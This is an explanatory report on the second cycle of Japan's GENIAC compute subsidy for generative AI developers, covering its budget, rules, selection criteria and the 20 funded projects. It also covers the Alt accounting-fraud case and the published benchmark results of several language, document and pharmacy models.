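# The second cycle of GENIAC, Japan's compute subsidy for AI developers (October 2024 to 2025)

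## How the second call worked: money, rules and selection criteria

GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, is a Japanese government programme that pays part of the fees for the computers on which organisations train generative AI models. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) launched it in February 2024 together with a public agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO). METI sets the policy and the budget, while NEDO runs the calls for proposals and pays the grants. According to METI's *生成AI開発力強化に向けた取組について* (2024), a slide deck from that September, the programme supports developers with data and knowledge as well as computing. For data, it brings developers together with users and with companies that hold useful data. For knowledge, METI runs events where developers meet one another and government officials.

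The subsidy is for foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt for particular uses. A domain-specific model is a foundation model for one industry, type of data or task, such as pharmacy or animation. Training from scratch starts from random weights, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Continued pre-training trains an existing model further on a large new body of data. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on examples of the desired behaviour. All three kinds of training run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel and that cloud companies rent out by the hour.

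The call and cycle numbers differ because the first cycle had two calls. NEDO took applications for it from 10 November to 11 December 2023 and from 16 February to 18 March 2024. It chose ten developers across the two calls, and their work ended on 15 August 2024. The second cycle had a single call, the third overall, open from 16 July to 23 August 2024. METI's *「競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について*, a notice to future applicants, counts calls rather than cycles, so its "fourth" call, of March 2025, opened the third cycle.

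### The budget

METI justified a subsidy by arguing that Japan had too little computing power for AI. The country's largest AI machine, ABCI at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, had a capacity of 0.8 exaflops (0.8 billion billion calculations a second), shared by about 3,000 users. METI estimated that the capacity used for the world's leading foundation models was more than ten times that. The government's supplementary budget for fiscal 2023 provided 156.6 billion yen for new computing capacity in Japan and 29.0 billion yen to speed up AI development.

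The 29.0 billion yen covers more than the second cycle, because the same budget line also pays for projects that link data holders with AI developers. The figure for the cycle alone is in METI's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業 研究開発計画* (2024), the 16 July 2024 version of the research plan for GENIAC's parent fund. That fund dates from 2020 and supports research on post-5G communications, including network equipment and chip manufacturing. METI included generative AI in the fund as a likely "killer application" of the post-5G era.

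In the July plan, METI capped total grants to developers in the second cycle at 24.5 billion yen. The caps for the first cycle were 8.4 billion yen for the November 2023 call and 1.0 billion for the February 2024 call. NEDO could spend about 2.6 times as much on the second cycle as on the first, for twice as many projects. An even split over 20 projects would give each about 1.2 billion yen. The cap limits NEDO's share of the costs and does not show what NEDO paid out. METI could also raise or cut allocations after the selection.

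METI's slide does not break down the 29.0 billion yen, so its relation to the cap has to be inferred. The caps for the two cycles add up to 33.9 billion, so the budget line could not have covered both in full, but it could have covered the July cap alone. The previous version of the plan, METI's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業 研究開発計画* (2024) of 28 June, sets ceilings of 3.0 billion yen for three studies on data and 0.75 billion for a contractor to support the programme. Together with the July cap, these come to 28.25 billion, which is close to the budget figure but does not confirm what it covered.

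### What the grant covered

The subsidy covered fees for using computing resources and the cost of data preparation by outside contractors. METI at first planned to subsidise computing alone. It set out that plan in *競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発に係る事前調査について*, a survey of likely applicants that ran from 12 to 25 April 2024, and kept the same rule in its plan of 28 June. In the survey, METI also asked respondents for detailed estimates of their data costs to help it settle the terms. It added outsourced data preparation on 16 July. The subsidy did not cover salaries, hardware purchases or data work by a developer's own staff.

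NEDO paid two thirds of the eligible costs for academic bodies and for smaller companies that met a definition in Japan's law on strengthening the management of small businesses. It paid half for all other companies. In the November 2023 call, NEDO had covered small firms' entire computing bill. METI introduced the two-thirds rate in the February 2024 call and kept it in the July call for the second cycle.

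For example, a developer that rents 256 GPUs and runs them around the clock for 182 days, about six months, uses 256 × 182 × 24 = 1,118,208 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of 500 yen per GPU-hour, this would cost about 559.1 million yen.

| Terms | NEDO pays (million yen) | Developer pays (million yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm, November 2023 call: full funding | 559.1 | 0 |
| Small firm or academic body, second cycle: two thirds | 372.7 | 186.4 |
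| Other company, second cycle: one half | 279.6 | 279.6 |

If the same start-up also paid a contractor 90 million yen to label data, NEDO would add 60 million yen under the July terms and nothing under the June terms. The average under the cap is 1.2 billion yen per project, a little over three times the start-up's computing grant, so some training runs could be much larger.

The money was not entirely free even to those who received it. For subsidised themes in the fund, METI attached a formula for paying back part of any profit:

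repayment = (A − B) × C ÷ D − E

A is the cumulative operating profit on products that use the results, B is the eligible cost of the project, and C is the grant. D is everything the developer spent on the project, including later spending to bring the result to market, and E is what the developer has already repaid. Suppose the start-up in the example makes 1 billion yen in operating profit and has spent nothing beyond the original 559.1 million. It owes (1,000 − 559.1) × 372.7 ÷ 559.1, or about 294 million yen. If it had spent another 500 million yen on the product after the project, D would be higher and it would owe about 155 million, so developers who keep investing repay less. If the model is only part of a product, METI counts only a fair share of the profit.

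Each project could run for up to six months. Slides by 秋元 (2025), a METI official, titled *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて*, give the cycle's dates as 18 October 2024 to 30 April 2025, with six months of funding in that period. According to the same slides, grants in the first cycle were for computing on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, while developers in the second could use any provider. But they had to agree the provider, the hours and the volume with METI and the programme's support contractor.

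### Who could apply, and for what kind of model

METI asked for ideas and chose among them instead of commissioning particular models. In the July plan, it argued that generative AI was at too early a stage for anyone to know in advance which models or teams were worth backing. Applicants had to be resident in Japan, keep their main base for developing foundation models there and commit to the work for the long term. Japanese subsidiaries of foreign companies could apply.

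A proposal had to take one of these routes:

- training a model from scratch;
- continued pre-training of an existing foundation model from any country;
- fine-tuning of a foundation model developed in Japan.

"Developed in Japan" meant that the original model's developer was a company, university or similar body that was legally registered and had a development base in the country. A Japanese start-up could take an American or Chinese model with open weights (parameters that anyone can download) and continue its pre-training at public expense, but it could not get a grant merely to fine-tune that model. This apparently reserved the cheapest route for projects that built on Japanese work. It is unclear how firm the line was in practice, because METI set no minimum amount of data or computing for continued pre-training and did not say whether a foreign model with further training in Japan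 counted as Japanese under the fine-tuning rule.

None of these routes required developers to build a model for a specific field. In April METI had listed such models as one category, alongside general language models, image models and models that combine language with other kinds of data. In July it dropped the list and kept only the distinction by training method. Developers could also build applications alongside the foundation model. The incentive to focus on particular industries came from how METI planned to judge proposals.

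Each successful applicant had to show that its model held a sufficient advantage by international comparison, measured against a target the applicant proposed. METI gave the example of reaching a given percentage of the best performance in machine translation. Developers could not build their models with data from common evaluation sets, of which METI named MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across many subjects), MT-Bench (a set of conversational tasks) and Jaster (a collection of Japanese language tests). The ban protects the results, because training on the test questions raises a model's score without making the model any better.

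Developers also had to evaluate their models regularly. For general-purpose language models, METI and the support contractor chose the benchmarks. Developers of other models could use existing benchmarks or write their own, after agreeing the details with METI. This was probably unavoidable, because many specialised tasks have no accepted test. As a result, a published score for a domain-specific model may come from a test written by the team that built it, and scores from different projects are hard to compare. Every developer had to publish its final evaluation results, but the grant did not require developers to release their models.

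### How METI and NEDO chose

Selection had two stages. METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau first checked how well each proposal fitted the policy's aims. NEDO, or a committee it appointed, then judged the technical side, including the prospects for practical use, and sought the bureau's approval for its choices. The deliberations were closed, and neither body answered questions about them. NEDO took 48 of the 55 days planned between the deadline and the decision, and the results came out on 10 October 2024.

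METI's April survey set out nine provisional criteria under three headings: the technology, the applicant, and practical and commercial use. METI gave no points or percentages, but it said it would give greater weight to two commercial criteria, the size of the market the applicant expected to win and how concrete and realistic its business plan was. It would also look closely at efforts to put the model to use, including whether the applicant had brought other companies on board. With this turn toward applications, it became easier to make a case for a call-centre or drug-discovery model, and harder than before to make one for a strong general model with no evident customer. METI's September slides likewise described the second cycle as support for models with more emphasis on practical use, in light of the first cycle and developments in Japan and abroad.

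The technical criteria were still demanding. METI asked for new ideas, ambitious numerical targets and an efficient estimate of the computing needed. It also asked about applicants' experience with large numbers of GPUs, the opinions of existing users and, for developers from the first cycle, what they had achieved with the earlier grant. The one compulsory item was fit with the research plan, which included respect for intellectual property in training data and existing models.

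Under the heading of novelty, METI asked whether a project was useful for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Its examples were an open development process and measures against toxic output and hallucination (models stating false things as fact). A separate openness criterion covered publishing technical details and releasing the model, code and data. Fairness and openness could both improve an applicant's chances, but neither was an entry requirement or one of the criteria that METI promised to weigh more heavily.

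### The targets of the parent fund

METI set two targets for the fund as a whole. At least 80% of completed themes should meet the technical goals that METI sets for each one on the advice of experts. At least 50% of the technologies should be in practical use about three years after each theme ends. Preliminary research and training programmes do not count toward either figure.

The second cycle is not due to be judged against the 50% target until roughly spring 2028, three years after its end. Even then, the result will be weak evidence of GENIAC's own performance. Generative AI models are one theme among dozens in METI's plan, along with base stations, memory and chip packaging, so the fund could reach both targets even if most GENIAC models found few users. METI also did not define practical use alongside the target, so a paid pilot with one customer and a product with a million users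 might both qualify.

Supervision during GENIAC projects was lighter than elsewhere in the fund. METI exempted GENIAC from interim milestones because the projects were short, and also from the mid-term reviews at which NEDO can stop other projects. Regular benchmark results were the main check on progress.

### What changed in later cycles

The third cycle kept the subsidy rates and put more weight on trials with users. NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025), the guidelines for applicants, capped the grants at 10 billion yen in total. NEDO assessed developers more favorably if they would test their model with outside users during the project, and held the others to a stricter standard of novelty and technical ambition. The subsidy now also covered the computing needed to run a model for trial users, as long as they could use the model for free.

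For the fourth cycle, NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026) went further, offering extra credit for trials with users and still more for trials with companies abroad. Smaller firms could also claim consumables and some travel. Projects that combined training from scratch with a user trial could run for up to a year, subject to approval by outside experts. This addressed a weakness of the earlier cycles, which gave developers six months both to build a model and to find out whether anyone wanted it.

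The selection criteria came to put more weight on trials and less on openness and fairness. The April 2024 criteria had a line on fairness and hallucination that does not appear in those of 2025 or 2026. NEDO still gave credit in 2025 for releasing models and code. In 2026 it asked developers to share what they had learned, for example in blog posts or talks, but said they did not have to publish their data, code or models.

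| Cycle and calls | Cap on grants | Share paid by NEDO | Length | Stated focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: November 2023, February 2024 | 8.4 billion and 1.0 billion yen | Small firms: all, then two thirds. Others: half | Up to 6 months, then up to 3 | Basic skills of model developers |
| Second: July 2024 | 24.5 billion yen | Small firms: two thirds. Others: half | Up to 6 months | Models with practical use in view |
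| Third: March 2025 | 10 billion yen | As in the second | About 6 months | Practical use, with a preference for trials with outside users |
| Fourth: January 2026 | About 10 billion yen | Small and mid-sized firms: two thirds. Large firms: half | 6 months, or up to 12 for models from scratch with a user trial | Extra credit for user trials, and more for trials abroad |

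## Who was chosen, who returned and who did not finish

NEDO announced 20 projects on 10 October 2024, and their developers presented their plans at a kickoff event in Tokyo the same day. METI (2024) reported that the plans covered both general-purpose models and models for particular fields, including cars, pharmaceuticals, customer service, animation, food and tourism.

The table draws on NEDO's project summaries and the developers' comments at the kickoff. The size of Alt's model comes from the company's press release. All entries are plans from the start of the cycle. Sizes are in billions (B) of parameters.

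| Developer | Kind of organisation | Field | Planned model | First cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABEJA | AI company | Business support | Two language models, up to 50B and up to 10B | Returning |
| AIdeaLab | Start-up | Video and animation | Three video generators: a light one, a general one and one for anime | New |
| AiHUB | Start-up | Animation | Image model for character design, in-between frames, backgrounds and colouring | New |
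| AI inside | AI company | Business forms | Large language model paired with small ones for simple work | New |
| EQUES | Start-up | Pharmacy | Language model, 7B to 9B | New |
| Kotoba Technologies Japan | Start-up | Speech | 8B model that takes in and produces speech directly | Returning |
| NABLAS | AI company | Food and retail | Models for text, images and video, up to 70B | New |
| Preferred Networks, Preferred Elements | AI company and its subsidiary | General language | Language model of up to 30B, trained from scratch | Returning |
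| SyntheticGestalt | Start-up | Drug discovery | Model of the 3D structure of up to 10 billion compounds | New |
| Turing | Start-up | Self-driving cars | Model of over 30B for vision, language and driving actions | Returning |
| Woven by Toyota | Toyota subsidiary | City streets | 7B model for video and language | New |
| Alt | Newly listed AI company | Office work | 70B language model that answers from retrieved documents | New |
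| JAMSTEC | Public research institute | Regional climate | Two models of about 8B, for corporate climate reports and local disaster plans | New |
| Karakuri | Start-up | Customer support | Agent of about 70B that plans and uses software tools | New |
| Stockmark | Start-up | Business documents | 100B model for text, charts and page layouts | Returning |
| DataGrid | Start-up | Image and video editing | Image and video generators and a deepfake detector | New |
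| Humanome Lab | Start-up | Drug discovery | 0.3B model of gene activity in cells | New |
| Future | IT company | Software development | Language models of 8B and 70B for Japanese and code | New |
| Ricoh | Office equipment maker | Company documents | Model for long documents with diagrams, size not stated | New |
| Ubitus, Deepreneur | Two companies | Tourism | 405B model for Japanese, Chinese, Korean and English | New |

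A model's size is a poor guide to how much training its team had planned. Ubitus and Deepreneur had the largest model because they started from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model by the American company Meta. They planned to continue its pre-training on 200 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Stockmark planned a model a quarter the size of theirs, pre-trained on about ten times as many tokens.

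Some of the targets would be easy for outsiders to check. SyntheticGestalt aimed for the top three on every standard benchmark in AI drug discovery, and Preferred Networks wanted its 30B model to beat its own 100B model from the first cycle on three sets of Japanese tests. Karakuri, however, aimed for the world's best score on a customer support benchmark it had not yet written. Stockmark wanted to match GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on public tests and outperform it on Stockmark's own set of documents with complex charts.

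Most developers planned to publish something, but often not their main model. Karakuri promised a model that companies could use commercially, and Preferred Networks planned to release its weights under a licence allowing academic research. Future intended to publish only its 8B model, and SyntheticGestalt only a small version of its molecular model. Kotoba planned to release the tools that prepare its training data and to offer its speech model as a preview. AiHUB planned to share part of its model with the National Institute of Informatics and similar bodies.

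### Returning developers

The first cycle's ten developers presented their results in September 2024 (METI, *Final Presentation Session Held for GENIAC Cycle 1 Developers!*, 2024). Five of them returned for the second cycle: ABEJA, Kotoba, Stockmark, Turing and Preferred Elements, which this time took part with its parent company. The other 15 projects went to newcomers.

The five that did not return were Sakana AI, ELYZA, Fujitsu, the National Institute of Informatics and the University of Tokyo. METI does not explain their absence or say whether they applied. The institute told the September audience that it would continue training its 172B model after its subsidised computing ended.

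Without the institute and the university, the second cycle had only one public research body, the Japan Agency for Marine-Earth Science and Technology (JAMSTEC). The institute and the university had also made some of the first cycle's broadest commitments to openness. The institute promised to publish its model, code and failures for commercial use, and the university planned to release all nine of its models.

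Several returning developers became less ambitious about size and looked for models that were cheaper or easier to sell. Preferred Elements had built a model with 100 billion parameters in the first cycle and tested training at a trillion. For the second, it planned a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and expected this to cut running costs by more than 90%. ABEJA moved from a general model, which it had compared with open models of around 100 billion parameters, to two smaller ones for specific business tasks.

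Turing changed both its model and its business plan. In the first cycle it intended to sell electric cars with its own self-driving system. By the second it planned to sell driver-assistance systems to carmakers and their suppliers. Kotoba continued to work on speech but wanted to move from consecutive to simultaneous interpreting. It planned to train on 600,000 hours of audio, a third of which it would generate with its own speech model.

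### The shift toward specialised models

The count below of general and domain-specific projects in both cycles is based on NEDO's summaries. The first-cycle plans are in NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システムの開発*, an overview of projects in the parent fund. A project counts as domain-specific if its planned model was for one industry, one task or one kind of data other than text. Projects that aimed at broad language ability, or at many kinds of office work, count as general.

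| Cycle | General | Domain-specific |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7: ABEJA, ELYZA, National Institute of Informatics, Preferred Elements, Sakana AI, Stockmark, University of Tokyo | 3: Fujitsu, Kotoba, Turing |
| Second | 3: ABEJA, Alt, Preferred Networks with Preferred Elements | 17: all others |

The share of domain-specific projects rose from 30% in the first cycle to 85% in the second. Stockmark is the only returning developer whose project moved from general to domain-specific, and that classification is debatable. In the first cycle it planned a language model for business use that would make fewer false statements, which is a general aim despite the commercial focus. In the second it planned a model for reading complex documents, which is a single task, although the underlying 100B language model could serve many others. Counting that project as general would mean doing the same for Ricoh's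 very similar one, which would leave 15 of the 20 projects domain-specific.

Turing's purpose was self-driving in both cycles, so it counts as domain-specific in both and does not contribute to the shift. But its main model from the first cycle, the 73B HERON, handled images and language, and someone classifying models by capability rather than purpose might call it general.

The shift does not depend on how the borderline cases are classified. A stricter rule would also leave out projects defined only by a kind of data, such as speech or video. That would remove Kotoba from both cycles, and AIdeaLab, DataGrid, Stockmark and Ricoh from the second, but the share would still rise from 2 in 10 to 12 in 20.

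Most of the shift from general to specialised models came from the change in participants. Of the 15 newcomers, 14 had domain-specific projects, while four of the five developers that left had worked on general models. At the September event, Ken Otani of Microsoft Japan, which had supplied computing for the first cycle, said instead that many developers had themselves moved from general to specialised models, and gave Kotoba and Stockmark as examples. NEDO's summaries support this for Stockmark, but Kotoba had planned a speech model from the start.

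### Alt Inc.

Alt (オルツ) sold software that transcribes meetings. It announced its selection in a press release on 21 October 2024, the day it received the formal grant decision (オルツ, 2024). It planned a 70B model that would look up documents before answering and be at least as accurate as GPT-4o. NEDO's summary adds that the project would focus on finance, insurance, investor relations, company rules, personnel and law.

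Alt put the total cost of its computing at about 790 million yen. At the cycle's subsidy rates, NEDO's share would have been about 527 million yen if Alt qualified as a small firm and 395 million if it did not. These sums are based on the plan and are not evidence that NEDO paid anything.

Alt listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange on 11 October, the day after its selection. Its securities report for 2024, filed the following March, falsely stated sales of 6.06 billion yen. Up to 90% of Alt's sales came from circular or fictitious transactions, according to *｢容疑者Xでお願いします｣* (倉沢, 2026), an article for the business publisher Toyo Keizai. The authorities arrested the founder and three other executives on suspicion of filing false securities documents.

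*日本環保新創驚爆騙局！前社長涉詐11億日圓遭逮捕，疑財報造假20年* (楊, 2026), a Taiwanese news site's summary of Japanese reports, gives the fullest account of the timing and the insolvency, though its headline wrongly calls Alt an environmental start-up. By this account, suspicions surfaced in April 2025, an investigation confirmed in July that most sales were fictitious, and the arrests followed in October. Alt had paid an advertising agency about 13.8 billion yen and received about 13.7 billion back as supposed sales.

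楊 also cites the newspaper Nikkei for 11.1 billion yen of fictitious sales over the three financial years to December 2024. This is plausible, because Alt's securities report shows total sales of 12.8 billion yen for those years. About 86% of the reported sales would then be false. A court-approved rehabilitation plan became final on 30 January 2026. The plan would pay creditors 31% of what Alt owed them, and possibly more if funds remained, before the company went into liquidation. The former finance chief, who had later become president, appeared in the Tokyo District Court on 17 July 2026, according to 倉沢 (2026), in *【詳報】｢オルツ粉飾事件｣元CFOの初公判で検察が明かした不正に加担した企業名と循環取引を指摘した監査法人名*.

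Alt did not present results with the other developers on 9 June 2025. In its report on that event, METI (2025) lists 19 projects and does not mention a twentieth. In its kickoff report, METI promises comments from 20 developers but includes only 19, again without Alt. That report is dated 27 December 2024, months before the suspicions surfaced, but METI could have edited it since, so the missing comment does not show when Alt left. NEDO's overview of the parent fund also exists in two undated versions. One includes Alt's project, and the other, NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システムの開発*, omits it without explanation.

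The scandal may have ended Alt's project, but METI and NEDO do not say so in these documents. They also do not say whether NEDO paid Alt any of the grant or recovered any money.

The selection process admitted Alt, whose accounts were already false when it applied to GENIAC in the summer of 2024. Alt had seriously overstated most of its sales in several financial periods from 2021 to 2024, according to the credit research firm Tokyo Shoko Research, which 楊 cites. But an auditor had approved its accounts for 2022 and 2023, and the stock exchange accepted the company in the same week as NEDO did, so a careful reading of those accounts might not have exposed the fraud. An applicant's finances still mattered, because each developer had to pay a third or half of its computing bill itself. It is unclear how NEDO checked that Alt could pay its share.

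### Three data studies

Alongside the 20 projects, METI started three studies on data, which were also presented at the kickoff. In its June 2024 research plan, METI divided the studies' maximum budget of 3.0 billion yen into 1.5 billion for building a new dataset, 900 million for cooperation between data holders and AI developers, and 600 million for work on obstacles that affect a whole industry. NEDO commissioned the studies instead of subsidising them.

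The telecommunications company SoftBank took on the dataset. It planned to record natural Japanese conversations in call-centre scenarios with about 30,000 participants, and to finish within a year. METI (2024) put the target at more than a million pieces of data. Macromill and Nippon Total Teleservices were SoftBank's partners for collecting it. Kotoba and Stockmark, two of the subsidised developers, were among the organisations that would help SoftBank manage and use the dataset. METI wanted feedback from model developers because there was no settled method for labelling speech data efficiently.

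Safie, which stores video in the cloud from more than 260,000 cameras, studied how companies could share data with AI developers. METI saw two main obstacles. Data holders worried about privacy and misuse, and they had no established way to earn a return on what they shared. Safie planned to train models on its customers' footage and test them on unsafe behaviour and vehicles at construction sites and on falls in care facilities.

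The third study went to OLM Digital, the research arm of an anime production company. It planned to work with several other studios on using AI for key frames, finishing and character design. METI was concerned that parts of the content industry still had business customs based on working without digital technology, and that workers in some industries feared AI would replace them. AIdeaLab and AiHUB were building anime models with GENIAC money at the same time, and both would need studios willing to use those models.

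## What the language, document and speech developers released

Four questions help in judging any result of the cycle:

- Can outsiders obtain the model, and under what licence?
- Did the developer train it from scratch or build on an existing model, and if so, whose?
- Who measured its performance, on which test and against which rivals?
- Is anyone using it?

The language, document and speech projects ranged from Stockmark's 100-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, to EQUES's pharmacy model, adapted from a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. Most of their published scores date from 2025. Several developers compared their models with GPT-4o, which stronger models have long since overtaken, so a win over it shows only how the models compared at the time.

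### Preferred Networks: 8 billion parameters instead of 30 billion

Preferred Networks finished with an ordinary 8B model instead of the 30B mixture of experts it had planned. In an interview for GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025), Shuji Suzuki, who led the pre-training, said that an 8B model had passed the original benchmark targets while still in training. The company then agreed the change with NEDO.

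Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the method:

1. The team used its 100B model to translate good English texts into Japanese and to rewrite articles from Japanese Wikipedia. It also generated code and mathematics problems.
2. It started larger models from the weights of smaller ones, which in early tests brought errors down faster than random starting weights did.
3. It trained a 31B model on 2 trillion tokens, then pruned it, keeping only the most important weights, until 8 billion parameters remained.
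4. It retrained the pruned model on 500 billion tokens to imitate the 31B model's predictions, a technique called distillation.
5. It fine-tuned the models on sample conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers.

Retraining the pruned model took about 55,000 × 10¹⁸ calculations, a fifth of what the company had used to train an 8B model without pruning. The pruned model also scored higher on JMMLU, a multi-subject exam in Japanese, with 0.635 against 0.572. But this reduction depends on already having a 31B model to prune, and training the 31B model took another 372,000 × 10¹⁸ calculations. The technical report ranks the pruned model above the 31B model, apparently because one of its tables swaps their scores. Elsewhere in the report, the 31B model scores higher, at 0.672.

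NEDO's results sheet compares the 8B model with the models that Preferred Networks had set out to beat:

| Test | Model to beat | Its score | New 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMMLU | PLaMo 100B | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Jaster, no examples in the prompt | PLaMo Prime (100B) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Jaster, four examples | PLaMo Prime (100B) | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Japanese MT-Bench | PLaMo Prime (100B) | 6.4 | 7.0 |
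| JHumanEval, programming tasks in Japanese | Llama 3 Swallow 70B | 0.6 | 0.70, with a debugger |

The company met most of its targets with a model less than a tenth the size of the old one. The coding result is weaker than it looks, because both the pruned and unpruned models missed the target in the technical report, which does not mention a debugger. The pruned 8B model solved 37% of the JHumanEval tasks, and the unpruned model solved 46%.

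If computing per token is proportional to model size, an 8B model needs about 92% less than a 100B model. That would meet Preferred Networks' target of cutting running costs by more than 90%, but neither document gives measured costs comparing the two models. On 22 May 2025, the company cut the price of PLaMo Prime, its commercial model, to a quarter or less of its previous price. The cut is consistent with much lower running costs but does not prove that they fell by 90%.

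The team also gave up some efficiency to make the models more reliable. Its first design attended to only the last 2,048 tokens in some layers and kept a compressed summary of earlier text, so memory use stayed constant regardless of text length. But in tests, the models could not retrieve a phone book entry more than 2,048 tokens back. The team widened the window to 32,000 tokens, and memory use then grew with the length of the text.

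Preferred Networks tested its models against foreign ones of similar size, with mixed results. Qwen3-8B-Base, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.714 on JMMLU and 0.604 on JHumanEval, well ahead of the pruned PLaMo model. PLaMo scored 0.725 to Qwen's 0.560 on pfgen-bench, a test of Japanese writing that Preferred Networks designed itself. PLaMo also averaged 0.87 to Qwen's 0.79 on the JMMLU questions about Japanese idioms, civics, geography and history.

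Of the ten developers, Preferred Networks has the clearest record of use. On 14 May 2025, PLaMo Prime became a standard part of Commons AI, a service for about 150 municipalities. This was eight days before the upgrade, so the municipalities presumably began with a first-cycle model. The company also launched a translation model, PLaMo Translate, that month. According to the Digital Agency's *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"*, the agency chose it for its own staff from December 2025 and planned to extend it to other ministries from 2026. Neither announcement gives the number of users.

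In October 2025, Preferred Networks announced PLaMo 2.1 Prime, which can choose which databases and outside systems to consult (*PFN Launches PLaMo 2.1 Prime with Enhanced AI Agent Functionality*, 2025). A base model for the next generation, *plamo-3-nict-2604-31b-base*, is available for download. The company has published some of its GENIAC models and sells others, including a version that banks can run on their own servers.

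### Stockmark: a document reader and a language model

Stockmark wanted to build a 100-billion-parameter model that could read business documents with charts and diagrams. There was demand for such a model. Japan Airlines, for example, said at a January 2025 GENIAC event for developers and possible customers that its in-house assistant had trouble interpreting charts (GENIAC, 2026).

Stockmark did not know enough about how to get the best final performance from pre-training a model as large as the one it planned. It first trained a 15B model on the amount of data planned for the large one, to check that the process would hold up. It tested its models after every 100 billion tokens, according to a report on the developers' mid-term meeting of 21 January (GENIAC, 2025).

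In the full training, Stockmark first trained the model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens of text, more than twice the 910 billion it had used for its first-cycle model. It then trained the model on 10 million pairs of images and text, including its own collection of documents, according to NEDO.

NEDO reports that the finished model beat GPT-4o on a Japanese version of ChartQA, a public test of questions about charts, and on BusinessSlideVQA, a test Stockmark made itself. On these results, the company exceeded its target for public tests, which was to match GPT-4o. The results sheet gives no scores, so the size of the lead is unknown.

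Anyone can download the language model. *Stockmark-2-100B-Instruct* (2025), a catalogue page by the American chip company NVIDIA, gives the model's exact size as 96 billion parameters and its release date as 24 September 2025. The model's training text was 60% English, 30% Japanese and 10% code. The page allows commercial use and cites both NVIDIA's open model licence and the permissive MIT licence. It also lists a score of 7.87 on Japanese MT-Bench, without other models' scores for comparison.

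This version accepts only text, so the chart-reading results do not apply to it. It is also expensive to run. NVIDIA tested it on four H100s, which were among the company's most powerful GPUs when the cycle began. Stockmark planned to build the document model into Anews and SAT, its services for finding and using business information. NEDO describes this as a next step and does not report any customers for the new model.

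### ABEJA: two models built on Qwen

ABEJA wanted the larger of its two models to lead the world on particular business tasks and the smaller one to be cheap to run. It built both on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and continued the pre-training on about 100 billion tokens, 70% Japanese and 30% English. It then added a "chat vector", the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its base model, which lets a model follow instructions without a full round of fine-tuning.

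ABEJA's larger model has 32 billion parameters. The company used it to train a 7-billion-parameter version by distillation. Featherless AI's *abeja/ABEJA-Qwen2.5-7b-Japanese-v0.1* (2025) lists the smaller one under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use.

ABEJA's models, which were built on Alibaba's Qwen, occasionally answered in Chinese even after continued pre-training. ABEJA suspected that the cause was either the chat vector or Chinese text in the synthetic data on which Alibaba had trained Qwen. It planned further training to address both.

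In ABEJA's *NEDOが推進する「GENIAC」プロジェクト 第二期事業の終了に伴う成果のご報告* (2025), the company announced that its small models had reached the world's highest level in Japanese. A more useful check comes from a competitor, because Preferred Networks included an early release of the 32B model in its own tests:

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B | ABEJA 32B | PLaMo 2 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMMLU | 0.786 | 0.802 | 0.672 |
| JMMLU, questions specific to Japan | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
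| pfgen-bench, Japanese writing | 0.587 | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| JHumanEval, coding tasks in Japanese | 0.628 | 0.463 | 0.488 |
| HumanEval+, coding tasks in English | 0.463 | 0.213 | 0.555 |

ABEJA's training clearly improved Qwen's Japanese writing and its knowledge of Japan. The coding scores fell sharply, possibly because the new data contained too little code or because the chat vector made the model less suited to these tests. None of the tests covers the business tasks ABEJA wanted the models for. According to NEDO's summaries, ABEJA planned to keep the models with task-specific training private, so outsiders may never be able to check whether it met that part of its target.

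ABEJA intended to offer the models to clients through its own platform. In the third cycle it worked on long documents and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), completing the project in March 2026. In June 2026 it won a place in the fourth cycle to build an agent for car maintenance with the used-car dealer IDOM.

### EQUES: a small model for pharmacy

Drug companies handle confidential documents that they may be unable to send to an outside AI service. EQUES, a start-up from the University of Tokyo, set out to build a model small enough for these companies to run themselves. *A Japanese Language Model and Three New Evaluation Benchmarks for Pharmaceutical NLP* (Ono, Sukeda et al., 2025) describes the result, JPharmatron, which is based on Qwen2.5-7B.

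The team also had to create most of its own tests. YakugakuQA has 3,021 questions from Japan's national pharmacist exams of 2012 to 2024. In NayoseQA, a model must match different names for the same drug, such as its brand and generic names. In SogoCheck, the model must find contradictions between two short texts, such as a storage temperature of 25°C in one and 26°C in the other.

The researchers continued Qwen's pre-training on three data mixes and merged in instruction-following ability. They compared the resulting models with Meditron, an open medical model also built on Qwen2.5-7B, and with GPT-4o. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

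| Model | Pharmacist exam | Drug names | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPharmatron, 2B tokens of Japanese pharmacy texts | 60.7 | 58.3 | 12.5 |
| JPharmatron, the same plus 8B tokens of English biomedical text | 54.8 | 62.6 | 22.0 |
| JPharmatron, both plus general text, 9B tokens after removing duplicates | 62.0 | 60.9 | 26.7 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1 | 58.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 86.0 | 39.1 |

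Adding the English texts lowered the model's exam score by about six points, leaving it barely ahead of Qwen's own 7B chat model, which scored 53.9. The third mix made up the loss. SogoCheck is the least reliable of the tests because it has only 200 pairs of texts. A language model wrote them, and Ono and colleagues concede that many contradictions written this way are too trivial or artificial.

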